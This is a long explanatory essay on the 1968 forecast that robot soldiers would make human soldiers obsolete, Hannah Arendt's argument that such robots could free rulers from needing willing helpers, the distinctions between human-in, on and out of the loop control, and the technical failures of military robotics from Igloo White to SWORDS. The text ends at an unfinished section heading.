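# Robot soldiers in place of human soldiers: the 1968 forecast and the arguments for human control of lethal force

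## What did the 1968 forecast say, and what would make it true?

A robot soldier is a machine that does a combat job in place of a human soldier, steered either by a person at a distance or by software. Writers, engineers and generals have forecast since the First World War that such machines would one day do the fighting, and armies now own many of them, such as drones that watch and bomb, guns that guard borders, and crewless vehicles that carry supplies forward. Arguments about these machines are usually about one of two questions: whether a state with enough of them would still need large numbers of people to be strong, and whether a machine should ever decide on its own to kill someone. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other, but the word "obsolete" in a 1968 forecast blurs the two questions.

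Meredith Wooldridge Thring, professor of mechanical engineering at Queen Mary College, London, made the forecast in "Robots on the March", his chapter in *Unless Peace Comes*, a collection on future weapons that Nigel Calder edited. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt soon cited the forecast in a magazine essay, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), and in the book that grew out of that essay, *On Violence* (1969), because she feared what robot soldiers would do to politics. She reported that "within a very few years" robot soldiers would have made "human soldiers completely obsolete", and her footnote gives page 169 of Calder's book. Her copy has underlining and lines in the margins, according to Bard College's *Unless Peace Comes* (2017), a catalogue entry for her personal library.

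### Thring's chapter

Although Thring predicted robot armies, his obituary in The Independent, *Professor M. W. Thring*, describes him as a "staunch pacifist". It reports that he took a double First in maths and physics at Cambridge in 1937, then turned down a doctorate there because he wanted to "get out into the world to help people". He worked on fuel and furnaces for years before turning to robots, first with automatic firefighting at Sheffield and then, from 1964, at Queen Mary. Queen Mary University of London (2024) counts him among the first professors of robotics at a British university.

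His laboratory was good at getting machines to move, though the examples here are not very close to a robot infantryman. The Science Museum's *Working model of a two legged walking machine in a carrying case* dates from about 1965, and Thring's college made it to show that a walking machine does not need automatic balancing. That Eric Alper's *Watch British Pathé's 1968 Robots Predict the Future* describes a 1968 newsreel in which a walking machine strides across a table, a colleague operates a model "centipede", and another colleague rides a carriage up a small staircase.

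The sources for the chapter's contents are Arendt's quotation and a review that Vivek Thangam, an engineer at the US Department of Energy, wrote more than fifty years later for the US Army War College's *War Room*. Arendt joined two quoted fragments with her own words, so she may have left out a condition Thring attached to the forecast, such as government funding. Neither Arendt nor Thangam reports why Thring thought a very few years would be enough.

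Thangam does report one technical expectation. Thring thought that engineers would solve object recognition within a decade, so by about 1978. Object recognition is the ability of a machine to tell, from a camera picture or some other sensor, whether the thing in front of it is a man, a tree or a truck. Thangam calls the date far too optimistic. The expectation is also a clue to what kind of robot Thring had in mind. If a person steers a machine by camera, the person does the recognising. Only a machine that finds its own targets has to do it unaided, so Thring was probably thinking of machines that run on software, at least in the long run. (The dates are a little awkward. A decade is longer than "a very few years", so either Thring thought early robot soldiers could manage without good recognition, or his "very few" was elastic.)

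The chapter includes a Walking Bomb, which Thangam describes as a heavily armed robot with armour protecting a nuclear device inside. On orders, it marches towards an enemy city, fires at anyone who opposes it, and explodes when it arrives. Thring reasoned that because the robot was slow, the people in the city would live with the horror of its approach, and the attacker could call it off if diplomats reached a settlement in time. Thangam says that such a weapon obviously would not work, and it is hard to disagree, since the defender would have a long time to destroy it.

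The Walking Bomb is a useful case because people still make the most important decision. They choose the target city, and they can change their minds while the robot is on its way. Thangam doesn't say whether a person or the robot chooses which defenders it shoots along the way.

Harvey Wheeler, a fellow at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions and co-author of the novel *Fail-Safe*, named that difference in the book's chapter on computers, "The Strategic Calculators". In Thangam's summary, Wheeler distinguished direct digital control, in which computers run the whole weapon system, from supervisory control, in which a human intervenes. Wheeler expected computers to reach well beyond the weapons themselves, into policy decisions and the running of military programmes, and he disliked where this led. According to Kirkus Reviews (1968), he thought that computers would turn every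 incident into a crisis, because the strategy that suits them is the pre-emptive strike. He thus imagined computers leaving no room for diplomacy, whereas the robot Thring imagined in the same book was slow enough to allow it.

Thring's forecast reads best as a warning, which may explain some of its haste. Kirkus Reviews described Calder's book as fourteen essays by sixteen scientists from six countries on the wars of the 1980s, and found all but two of the contributors "quietly horrified" by the prospects. The two exceptions wrote about conventional and guerrilla war, which puts Thring among the horrified. The review also lists the use of robot soldiers against civilian populations among the book's themes.

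At least one early reader did not believe the forecast. In *Dialogue or Die*, a January 1969 review, William Higinbotham agreed with the contributors that arms control offered a better chance of survival than new arms did. He praised several chapters, including Wheeler's, but found the chapter on automatic warfare "unconvincing and weak". He gave no reasons, but he had run the instrumentation division of Brookhaven National Laboratory for twenty years and knew more than most reviewers about what electronics could do.

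### An old idea by 1968

The idea of a robot soldier was at least fifty years old by 1968. In 1918 the American publisher Hugo Gernsback presented an "automatic soldier" for the trenches. Gizmodo's *Tremble Before the Daleks of 1918* reprints his argument that even brave men lose morale under gas and shellfire, while machines do not, and that it is more humane to put machines there. A few years later, Karel Čapek portrayed robots more darkly in his play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". In a passage that Michigan Tech's *Robots at War* (2022) quotes, one character asks why the factory keeps selling robots by the thousand as soldiers, and another answers that the manager cannot know what his customers want them for.

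American newspapers preferred the hopeful version. In December 1926 the *San Antonio Light* printed a picture of the robot soldier of the future and suggested that the "doughboys" of the First World War might give way to "iron boys". Gizmodo's *Doughboys Become Iron Boys to Fight Wars of the Future* notes that some articles went further and imagined wars in which one nation's robots beat another's and no human died. Gizmodo's *When Wars Are Fought With Robot Soldiers (1935)* finds the theme repeatedly in 1930s newspapers. One set of drawings from July 1935 includes robots with machine guns for heads, a robot military band, and a hospital for repairing robot soldiers.

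Engineers with military customers were more modest, and two of their designs for walking machines kept a soldier at the controls. In 1940 the British firm W. H. Allen designed a walking armoured fighting machine. According to *1940 – Walking SuperTank*, the operator of the demonstration model used each of his limbs to move one of its legs through flexible cables. From 1962 General Electric studied a walking machine for the US Army, with the operator inside.

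The closest precursor to Thring's forecast came from Omond Solandt, chairman of Canada's Defence Research Board. *Mechanism in Warfare* (1950), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported his view that robots might replace the infantry in a third world war. Solandt said that scientists already had the knowledge and engineers had only to apply it. The machines would have sensors to collect information, a "brain" to weigh it and choose a course of action, and motors to carry out that action. They would do everything a man can do in combat, mostly quicker and better.

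Solandt expected robots to replace infantrymen at the front, but he added a caution, missing from the fragments of Thring, that machines "will not eliminate men from a future war". The army would still need people to devise, build, control and repair the machines. Their work would be harder and possibly safer.

People have also thought soldiers were no longer needed for reasons other than robots. Michael Ferguson (2025) recalls in *Ghost in the Machine* that in 1955 some Americans wanted the Air Force to absorb the Army because they thought nuclear weapons had made land warfare obsolete. The Army then had roughly as many people as all the US services combined had on active duty in 2024.

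### Who pulls the trigger

Later debates draw finer distinctions than Wheeler's two kinds of control. The SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun that stands in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea, can illustrate them. The magazine Lightspeed describes it as capable of seeking and shooting human targets autonomously. In this hypothetical example, an army can run a gun of this kind in any of four ways, regardless of how the soldiers there really use it.

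- **Remote control.** A soldier in a bunker watches the camera picture, spots an intruder, aims the gun and fires it. The gun is a remotely controlled weapon, and the soldier does all the choosing.
- **Human in the loop.** Software spots the intruder and aims. The gun then waits, and it fires only if the soldier approves that particular attack.
- **Human on the loop.** Software spots the intruder, aims and fires. The soldier watches and can stop it, but if the soldier does nothing, the gun shoots.
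- **Human out of the loop.** The soldier switches the gun on and has no further part in what it does.

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The sentry gun meets that definition when the human is out of the loop, and also when the human is on it, because a soldier who could have stopped the shot but didn't has not intervened. At least 30 countries have defensive systems with a human on the loop, and some of the systems are decades old, according to an interview from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* excerpted in Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*.

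As Thangam summarises it, Wheeler's supervisory control covers both a soldier who must approve an attack before it happens and a soldier who can only veto one. If the soldier is distracted, nobody is killed in the first case, but someone is killed in the second because no one vetoed the attack.

The word "autonomous" is also unclear unless we know which tasks the machine does on its own. The Institute of Network Cultures' *That Others May Die* (2018) describes the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, as capable of remotely controlled or autonomous operations. That could mean only that the aircraft can fly itself along a route, as airliners do. If a person still chooses every target and approves each missile, the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

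### Four things "obsolete" can mean

A forecast that human soldiers will be "completely obsolete" could be claiming any of the following.

- **A machine can do a soldier's task.** It stands guard, scouts a road or drops a bomb as well as a soldier would.
- **Replacement in combat.** People no longer fight at the front.
- **Independence from manpower.** A state's military strength no longer depends on how many people serve it, and "people" here includes the mechanics, suppliers, operators and commanders.
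- **Removal of human decision.** No person decides on particular attacks.

A Reaper drone flown by a pilot at a base far from the war does a task that once needed a crew in the air over the target, and nobody on the attacking side is in danger during that mission. But a person still decides when to fire, and the attacking side still depends on manpower. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) points out that people must build, program and maintain drones, and it concludes that no tyrant is fully autonomous. Solandt had said much the same about his mechanisms in 1950.

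Small drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine take a soldier out of the aircraft or the assault, but their operators are often close to the front, where, as UnHerd points out, the enemy can attack them. In this case the machine does a soldier's task, but none of the other conditions on the list is met.

An army can also remove human decision from some killings without replacing its soldiers. A landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim at the moment it goes off. Lightspeed does not class it as a robot, because a robot has to sense its surroundings, make some kind of decision and act on it, and that seems right. But mines have killed this way for as long as they have existed, and the armies that laid millions of them still had millions of infantry.

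Writers who want soldiers off the battlefield tend to conflate replacing soldiers in combat with automating their decisions. The Strategist's *The battlefield is no place for soldiers* argues that no human should do work so painful, tedious and dangerous if there is a reasonable alternative. This is a strong case for replacing soldiers in combat, and Gernsback made it in 1918. The article then links replacing soldiers to automating human decisions, as though the first required the second. In practice it may, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a link that was harder to jam would weaken this reason for automation.

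For Thring's "completely obsolete" to come true, machines would have to do more than one of a soldier's jobs. At a minimum, it seems, they would have to replace soldiers in all combat, including holding ground, and not only in bombing and guard duty. Making an army independent of manpower would be a much bigger change, since an army could withdraw all its people from the front and still need many of them elsewhere. The forecast doesn't require removing human decisions, because remotely controlled machines could in principle do all the fighting while people made every choice to fire. Later forecasts have been easier to check. Ferguson cites General Robert Cone, a former head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, who suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. This gives a share and a date, but leaves open whether the remaining troops would fight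 or maintain robots.

Arendt understood the forecast to mean independence from manpower. She wrote that robot soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely", but she still described "one man with a push button" who can destroy whomever he pleases. That man is in the loop and may approve every killing himself, but he needs nobody's help to carry it out.

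## Why did Hannah Arendt think robot soldiers would change politics?

Arendt thought that every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out his violence, and that those people can refuse. She wrote only one sentence about a man with a push button, and it makes little sense without her unusual definitions of power and violence.

### What she meant by power and violence

Arendt complained that most political theorists see violence as simply the most flagrant form of power. Mao Zedong said that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and the American sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that "the ultimate kind of power is violence". If they are right, it is hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's.

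Arendt defined power as the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group, never to one person, and lasts only as long as the group holds together. A president is "in power" because a number of people have empowered him to act in their name, and he loses that power if they desert him. She defined violence as the use of implements to multiply a person's natural strength. It doesn't depend on numbers or on anyone's opinion. A robber with a knife gets complete obedience from his victim without anyone's support, and one machine-gunner, as Arendt put it in the magazine essay, can hold hundreds of well-organised people at bay.

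The extreme form of power is therefore "All against One", and the extreme form of violence is "One against All", which is impossible without weapons. Arendt admitted that power and violence nearly always come mixed. (She also separated both from strength, force and authority, but the robot passage doesn't depend on those.)

### From weapons to supporters

Arendt spreads her argument over about ten pages and never numbers its steps. Laid out in order, they are roughly these:

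1. A government's weapons are useless unless people are willing to use them.
2. Those people use them only while they obey orders.
3. Whether they obey depends on opinion, meaning how many of them still support the government.
4. So even a tyrant, who rules against everyone else, needs a group of supporters to do the violence for him.

Arendt draws on a handful of historical cases. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she says, yet the twentieth century was full of revolutions, some of them successful. The advantage in weapons lasts only while the army and police are willing to use them. Once they no longer are, the weapons can change hands, as they did within a few hours in Hungary in 1956.

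Hungary also shows a limit of this argument, because a ruler whose own people have deserted him can survive on foreign soldiers. Richard Bernstein (2011) recalls in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* that Soviet tanks crushed the uprising. The Hungarian government had lost its own armed men, but the Soviet crews still obeyed. This is consistent with Arendt's premises, since the tanks needed willing crews.

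In May 1968 a student revolt shook the French state, and President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders. Arendt called the trip a walk to Canossa, where a German king went in 1077 to beg a pope's forgiveness. As the generals' superior, de Gaulle could have sent them an order, but she argued that he went in person because he needed their support, and that he got it by making concessions.

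Her other two domestic cases, totalitarian rule and slavery, are harsher. A totalitarian ruler governs by torture, but he needs secret police to carry it out and informers to tell them whom to arrest. Slaves always outnumbered their owners, and Arendt thought the owners kept control more through solidarity with one another than through their weapons. She cites Xenophon, who wrote that the citizens of a Greek city acted as unpaid bodyguards for each other against their slaves.

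Arendt also uses the example of Vietnam, but it supports a different claim. American soldiers were far better armed than their opponent and mostly used their weapons when ordered to, yet they could not defeat an ill-equipped but well-organised force. They failed because killing people does not get the survivors to cooperate, and nothing in Arendt's account suggests that robots would be any better at securing cooperation.

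The claim that obedience rests on opinion is the easiest step to attack, because soldiers may obey out of fear. Arendt herself says that a gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience", so a ruler could try to control his army by pointing guns at it. Presumably she would reply that somebody has to hold those guns and somebody else has to keep that person in line, so the chain has to end with people who act willingly. This reply is good but incomplete. A regiment in which every soldier hates the dictator will still obey him if each soldier expects the others to shoot anyone who disobeys.

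Arendt partly allows for this. She says that "utterly impotent regimes" can last a long time if nobody tests them, and that terror works by isolating people until anyone they meet might be an informer. So "support" in her argument must sometimes mean very little, such as soldiers not all refusing orders at once. But the dictator still depends on their not refusing, and her argument about robot soldiers requires only that dependence.

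### Where the robots come in

If a weapon can move, aim and fire by itself, a government no longer needs soldiers who are willing to use it, and what soldiers think of the government stops mattering. This is why Arendt says robot soldiers are the only development that could change the "fundamental ascendancy of power over violence".

Arendt had just rejected a similar claim, that modern weapons would put an end to revolution. Writers on revolution had been predicting this for decades. Franz Borkenau, for example, concluded from the Spanish Civil War that any new revolution would probably meet the most efficient and ruthless machinery yet in existence. Arendt answered that the gap in weapons between governments and rebels had always been so wide that technical improvements made hardly any difference. By that reasoning, robots would be an exception because, unlike tanks and bombers, they have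 no crews who could change sides, and not because of their firepower.

A ruler with 10,000 remotely controlled weapons and an operator for each would be about as dependent on other people as one with human soldiers. The operators would be safe from a crowd they fired on, but he would still need 10,000 people willing to fire. To act alone, with one push button, he would need machines that can take a general order, such as clearing a city square, and choose whom to kill. Arendt was not writing about the morality of autonomous weapons, but the ruler she feared would probably need them.

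Someone who commanded robot soldiers could win any direct clash. Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler. But she did see exceptions, and Bernstein points out in *Violence* that she held up occupied Denmark as an example of effective nonviolent protest against the deportation of Jews. Protest like that can work by shaming the people who have to carry out the order, or by changing their minds, but it can't shame a robot.

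But the ruler could not create power with his robots, because in Arendt's theory violence can destroy power and never produce it. She believed that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because more of it would have paralysed the whole country. A ruler with robots that can only kill would run into the same problem. (Robots that could also run the farms and railways might solve it for him, but she doesn't consider those.)

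### The essay and the book

Arendt's argument grew out of a 1967 panel in New York on "The Legitimacy of Violence". Bernstein reports that the other speakers included Noam Chomsky and the poet Robert Lowell. Arendt must have added Thring's forecast later, because Calder's collection did not come out until 1968. The forecast was in her essay when the *New York Review of Books* published it on 27 February 1969, and she kept it in the book, whose copyright page gives both 1969 and 1970.

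Arendt mentions robot soldiers twice in each version. She first lists them among the things "we know" about new weapons, next to biological weapons cheap enough for small countries. The push-button passage comes much later. In the book, she linked the two passages with the words "as previously mentioned" and added that even a tyrant needs helpers, "though their number may be rather restricted".

Arendt attacks the "scientifically minded brain trusters" who were then advising governments. She says they start with a hypothesis, treat it as a "fact" within a few paragraphs, and derive further non-facts from it until everyone has forgotten that it was speculation. She argues that forecasts only project present trends, and hold only if nobody acts and nothing unexpected happens. This is a very good criticism, but two pages later she makes the same mistake by listing Thring's forecast, which was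 one engineer's guess, among the things that "we know".

Arendt's "we know" doesn't seem ironic, because she draws a serious conclusion from the list. In the essay she writes that the new weapons amount to "a reversal" in the relationship between power and violence, and in the book she calls this "a complete reversal". However, she became a little more careful about the timing. In the essay she writes that the violence at a country's disposal "may no longer be" a reliable sign of its strength, and in the book that it "may soon not be".

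The slip damages Arendt's claim about a reversal, because she says the reversal is already under way, which requires most of the items on her list to be true. It does much less harm to the push-button passage, which is conditional because it says that robot soldiers "could" change the ascendancy of power and would "conceivably" let one man destroy whomever he pleased. This argument only requires robot soldiers to be possible. Even if Thring's date were wrong by a century, Arendt would still have identified something that rulers depend on and might one day no longer need.

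The danger Arendt describes would probably grow gradually, well before one person could run an army alone, although she makes it sound all-or-nothing. On her own account, a government's power depends on how many people support it. A ruler who needs 500 loyal technicians instead of 50,000 loyal soldiers still depends on other people, but he can choose them more carefully and pay them much more.

Arendt also cut the reference to soldiers risking their lives from the book. In the essay, she says that a government is safe as long as its forces are prepared "to risk their lives and use their weapons", while in the book they only have to be prepared to use their weapons. The essay's wording is more useful today, because a drone pilot at a distant base has to be willing to kill but not to die, so the state has less to ask of him. *The Drone Penal Colony* reports a related argument by the French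 philosopher Grégoire Chamayou that drone warfare alters "the State's relation to its own subjects". The article contrasts this with an older picture of politics that assumes soldiers risk death.

### Is her definition of power too narrow?

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance to get one's own way against resistance. By that definition the man with the push button would be the most powerful person who ever lived, while by Arendt's he would have no power at all. The dispute is partly about the word "power", since they would agree about how many people he could kill.

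Jürgen Habermas (1977), in *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power*, raised a more serious difficulty. He read her as saying that power is people's ability to agree on a common course of action through unconstrained communication. On that definition, strategic action, most obviously war, is "essentially unpolitical" and a matter for experts. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) notes that he found her useful on where power comes from rather than how people use it. Jeffrey Flynn's *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* explains that Habermas later distinguished the communicative power that citizens generate by reaching agreement from the administrative power with which a state carries out its laws. An army following orders seems much closer to administrative power than to communicative power.

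If Habermas read Arendt correctly, it is hard to explain why she calls the secret police and their informers the totalitarian ruler's "power basis", since they do not reach their views through free discussion. Without them, she loses her best example of a tyrant who depends on others. Charles Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argued that Habermas had fundamentally misunderstood her concept, and her phrase about the secret police suggests that she meant something broader. Her definition requires only that people act in concert, which a gang of torturers can do. This broad reading is less inspiring, but the argument about robots depends on it.

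Bernstein defends the sharp distinction as it stands. He connects power to Arendt's other ideas about politics, especially persuasion among equals, which puts him closer to Habermas's reading than to the example of the gang. He grants that her definitions look arbitrary at first and that she exaggerates, but he says she did so on purpose. He quotes a 1952 letter in which she told the philosopher Karl Jaspers that "It's the nature of thought to exaggerate". The exaggeration lets readers notice moments when unarmed people achieve something by acting together, which they will miss if they think all power is really force.

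This works well as a defence of a way of looking at politics, but less well for a claim about what robots would do, because a theory that exaggerates how much rulers need support will also exaggerate what happens when they stop needing it. Bernstein cites a prediction that is better evidence for Arendt. In 1958 she wrote that the Hungarian uprising pointed to a "sudden and dramatic collapse" of the Soviet system rather than a gradual return to normality. Communist governments across Eastern Europe did collapse suddenly in 1989. This is only one success, but most experts' forecasts about the Soviet bloc were worse.

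### Can the mechanics refuse?

Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's 2013 essay on drones, thinks the people who build, program and repair the robots would be a poor substitute for soldiers who can say no. He argues that it is "far easier for programmers and electricians to justify doing their jobs" than it is for soldiers and secret agents, whose jobs are to kill and arrest dissenters.

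He offers no evidence, but the claim has some merit. A programmer may write navigation software that could steer either a supply truck or a weapon, and she may finish it years before anyone gives the order to fire. A soldier facing a crowd knows what he is about to do and can refuse on the spot, whereas the programmer would have to refuse in advance, without knowing that a massacre is coming. Arendt's own writing gives Berkowitz some support. She described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system in which no one can be held responsible, and Bernstein recalls how struck she was that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, could plan and calculate but did not think about what he was doing.

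Chamayou makes a similar suggestion in The New Inquiry's *Droning On*, where he asks whether killing from a distance produces "compartmentalized psyches" that cannot reflect on their own violence. He does not report this as a finding, and his question concerns the whole society behind the drones as much as its technicians.

There are also reasons to doubt Berkowitz. Governments have rarely struggled to recruit secret police, so the job can't be very hard to justify. And some of the people who build these systems do object. Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, recount that the Pentagon called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "a liar with a god complex" in a dispute over the use of the company's AI for weapons and surveillance. Officials probably wouldn't have insulted him if the company's objections made no difference to them.

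Unlike programmers' work, mechanics' work never ends. If all the mechanics walked out, the machines would gradually stop. That might end a long war or a long occupation, but it could still be too slow to stop a massacre. A ruler who wants to clear a square needs his robots for only an afternoon, and they can probably run that long without a service.

A ruler would also have to replace his informers, who are half of the "power basis" that Arendt describes. Berkowitz (2022) takes up this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, but he credits Arendt with more foresight than she had. He writes that she saw how helpful artificial intelligence (AI) would be to authoritarian regimes, but the passage he quotes is about robot soldiers and does not mention AI. The financier George Soros, whose speech Berkowitz is discussing, does argue that AI favours repressive governments, because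 it is particularly good at producing instruments of control. If software can watch everybody, the secret police need fewer informers, though they still need people or machines to make the arrests.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz gives a reason to worry that people who are able to refuse to fire may not do so. Schwarz (2018), in *Death machines*, draws on Arendt to argue that technological habits of thought already shape and limit how people think about the ethics of war. As Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2018) summarises her, people have come to see themselves as more fallible than their machines and to trust the machines' abilities more than their own. Her main example is the signature strike, in which a drone crew attacks people because their pattern of behaviour looks suspicious, often without knowing who they are. The person at the controls could refuse to fire, but he has little reason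 to if he believes the system is more reliable than he is. The ruler then gets much of what Arendt feared from robots, even though a person still operates the weapon.

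## Why did the forecast fail in the decades after 1968?

Several decades after Thring's forecast of "very few years", armies still sent people to do the infantry's work. The United States alone spent billions of dollars on the problem, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the failure. The main trouble was controlling a robot on the ground. A person can steer it by radio, but walls, hills and jammers can block the signal. Software can steer it only by recognising what is in front of the cameras, which it couldn't do for most of this period.

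### The electronic battlefield

The first big attempt began before Thring's chapter came out. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted a barrier of mines and sensors to stop troops and supplies from reaching the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the part that survived, a system for monitoring the Ho Chi Minh Trail through the jungles of Laos. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sounds or ground tremors. Other aircraft circled and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out where a convoy was heading and when it would get there. Pilots then bombed that stretch of the trail, sometimes within five minutes.

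General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, at first thought the barrier "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", since any fence needs soldiers to cover it. He later became much keener on sensors. In October 1969 he told an audience of Army supporters that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield" (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). He argued that the Army had plenty of firepower in Vietnam but couldn't find the enemy, so the infantry spent more and more of its time searching. If sensors could track the enemy continuously, he reasoned, the Army would need fewer troops to search for him and pin him down.

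The Texas Observer (1969) fairly reported this as a diminished need for foot soldiers. But Westmoreland also expected "a continuing need for highly mobile combat forces", so he forecast a smaller infantry, whereas Thring forecast an obsolete one.

Even the smaller claim is doubtful. In *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, Nalty (2005) concludes that the bombing campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. The system cost more than $2 billion to set up and about $200 million a year to run. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, but American intelligence agencies discounted the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Senate staff noted that one year's total exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The critics may have exaggerated too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which cites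 an Air Force historian who found that the claims roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. But the match is weak support for the claims because, as Nalty points out, North Vietnam may have imported many of those trucks for its coming offensive and not to replace losses.

Wind, thunder and frogs set off the sensors. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to create false alarms, and hung up buckets of urine to fool the sensors that detected people by smell. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep flying over anti-aircraft guns to drop replacements. The sensors also only worked on routes the Americans already knew about, and the trail network may have reached 12,000 miles.

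The sensors also couldn't identify anyone. This mattered less on the jungle trail, where the Americans treated any truck as hostile. But when commanders considered using the sensors to police a ceasefire in 1972, General Lucius Clay objected that they could not "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic".

In 1970 Senator Barry Goldwater called the sensors "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". The mood in Congress changed in March 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some of the tanks had come all the way down the trail undetected. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had detected unusual traffic, but conceded that the data hadn't indicated a full-scale invasion and that sensors could not help against four divisions anyway.

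The "automated" battlefield also needed a lot of people. About 400 worked at the centre in Thailand, and each of the original relay aircraft carried a crew of 17 or 18. The Air Force replaced those aircraft with a small plane that could fly without a pilot, but it carried one on every operational flight.

### Teaching a vehicle to see

While the Air Force was listening for trucks, computer scientists were finding out how hard it is for a machine to recognize objects by sight. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) traces the work back to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in 1969. Shakey worked indoors among simple blocks. It could work out that it needed a ramp to reach a block on a higher level, then find one and push it into place. But each move of a few metres took about an hour, most of it spent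 processing the camera's pictures.

Shakey's designers considered perception a secondary matter and left it to research assistants. Thring probably made the same mistake, which is a natural one. People see without effort but have to work at logic puzzles, so they easily assume that seeing is simpler for a machine too. Around 1978, Thring's deadline for object recognition, Hans Moravec's robot cart at Stanford needed ten minutes of computing for every metre it moved, and outdoors it went about 15 metres before shadows confused it.

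In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Strategic Computing and spent over $1 billion on it in ten years, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. The programme's showpiece was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine meant to drive itself. DARPA wanted it to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, but it averaged 3 km/h in 1985 and reached a top speed of 20 km/h in 1987. Off the road, DARPA wanted 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h in 1989. The vehicle managed 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about three-quarters of its runs, on a course that a person in a pickup truck drove at 10 km/h.

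Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, explains why the roads were so difficult for the vision system, which worked differently from one day to the next. It could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, but not after heavy vehicles had tracked dirt onto the tarmac. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and confused the system. The engineers also needed different programs for different roads. One worked only on flat ground, and another could handle hills but not curves.

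The vehicle did worse in open country. Its laser scanner measured shape, and a dense bush has much the same shape as a boulder, so the vehicle avoided bushes it could have driven through. Ditches were even harder to detect. A follow-up project in the 1990s improved on all this, but by its end nobody had shown that the vehicles could drive in the wet or detect a fence. Nobody had worked on the special problems of cities either, or on recognising a distant line of trees, which is one of the first things a scout looks for.

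These results probably overstate what the vehicles could do. The National Research Council notes that the researchers chose cross-country routes with no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. Roland describes how DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, which pushed the contractor towards whatever would work on the day. One program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked on roads but not in a car park.

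Power was also a problem. The Autonomous Land Vehicle had to carry a diesel engine, generators, three racks of computers and an air-conditioning system to cool them. It was ten feet high and weighed eight tons, too large to fit through the doorways that infantry use.

The one real success came from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers built a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and trained it by letting it observe a person driving. By 1991 it was steering a vehicle on roads at over 80 km/h, only a year after DARPA's deadline. Learning from examples was much more promising than tuning the software by hand for every kind of shadow. But roads are about the easiest ground to drive on, and an army also has to fight off-road.

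### Armed robots in Iraq

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. The Army was meanwhile planning Future Combat Systems, a programme to rebuild itself around electronics and robots. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, valued the programme at $127 billion and called it the most expensive military contract in American history. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. The programme also included crewed vehicles and a communications network, so its cancellation is weaker evidence about robots than the price suggests.

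The much smaller SWORDS project is more revealing. The Boston firm Foster-Miller made a tracked bomb-disposal robot called TALON, which the firm estimated had carried out about 20,000 jobs in Afghanistan and Iraq. For SWORDS, the Army had the firm add a remotely controlled gun mount to TALON. In December 2004 the Army announced that SWORDS would go to Iraq early the next year. It sent only three, in 2007, at $230,000 each, and they never fired a shot there.

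The Army didn't explain why. An Army official said at a conference that on at least one occasion the gun "started moving when it was not intended to move". Foster-Miller denied that this had happened in Iraq or recently, and blamed three minor incidents in early testing on faults such as a loose wire. Strange Horizons lists a fragile gun mount and poor vision as possible reasons, but calls radio problems the most likely one. This is informed guesswork, but a good deal of evidence supports it. In earlier tests the robot had sometimes ignored commands, or obeyed them up to eight seconds late. Foster-Miller claimed a range of over a kilometre across open ground, but Iraqi cities are full of concrete walls. American troops also carried more than 10,000 portable jammers to stop roadside bombs, so much of the interference came from their own side. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested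 fourteen search-and-rescue robots in 2007, radio interference had "serious-to-catastrophic" effects on ten of them.

The engineers made SWORDS ignore any command that didn't arrive immediately, which made it safer but less useful in a firefight.

Armed robots were nearly the same machines as bomb-disposal robots, but a delay was more dangerous. If a bomb-disposal robot freezes for eight seconds, the operator can wait, whereas an armed robot that fires eight seconds late may hit someone who has since put his hands up, or an American who has walked into the line of fire. A robot can therefore be good enough to do one of a soldier's tasks for years before anyone is willing to arm it.

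The 2015 deadline for ground vehicles passed with few results. In a 2017 monograph for the U.S. Army War College, Robert Bunker described armed robots as still in their first, experimental phase. Soldiers usually operated them with cables and laptop-like controllers.

### Why aircraft came first

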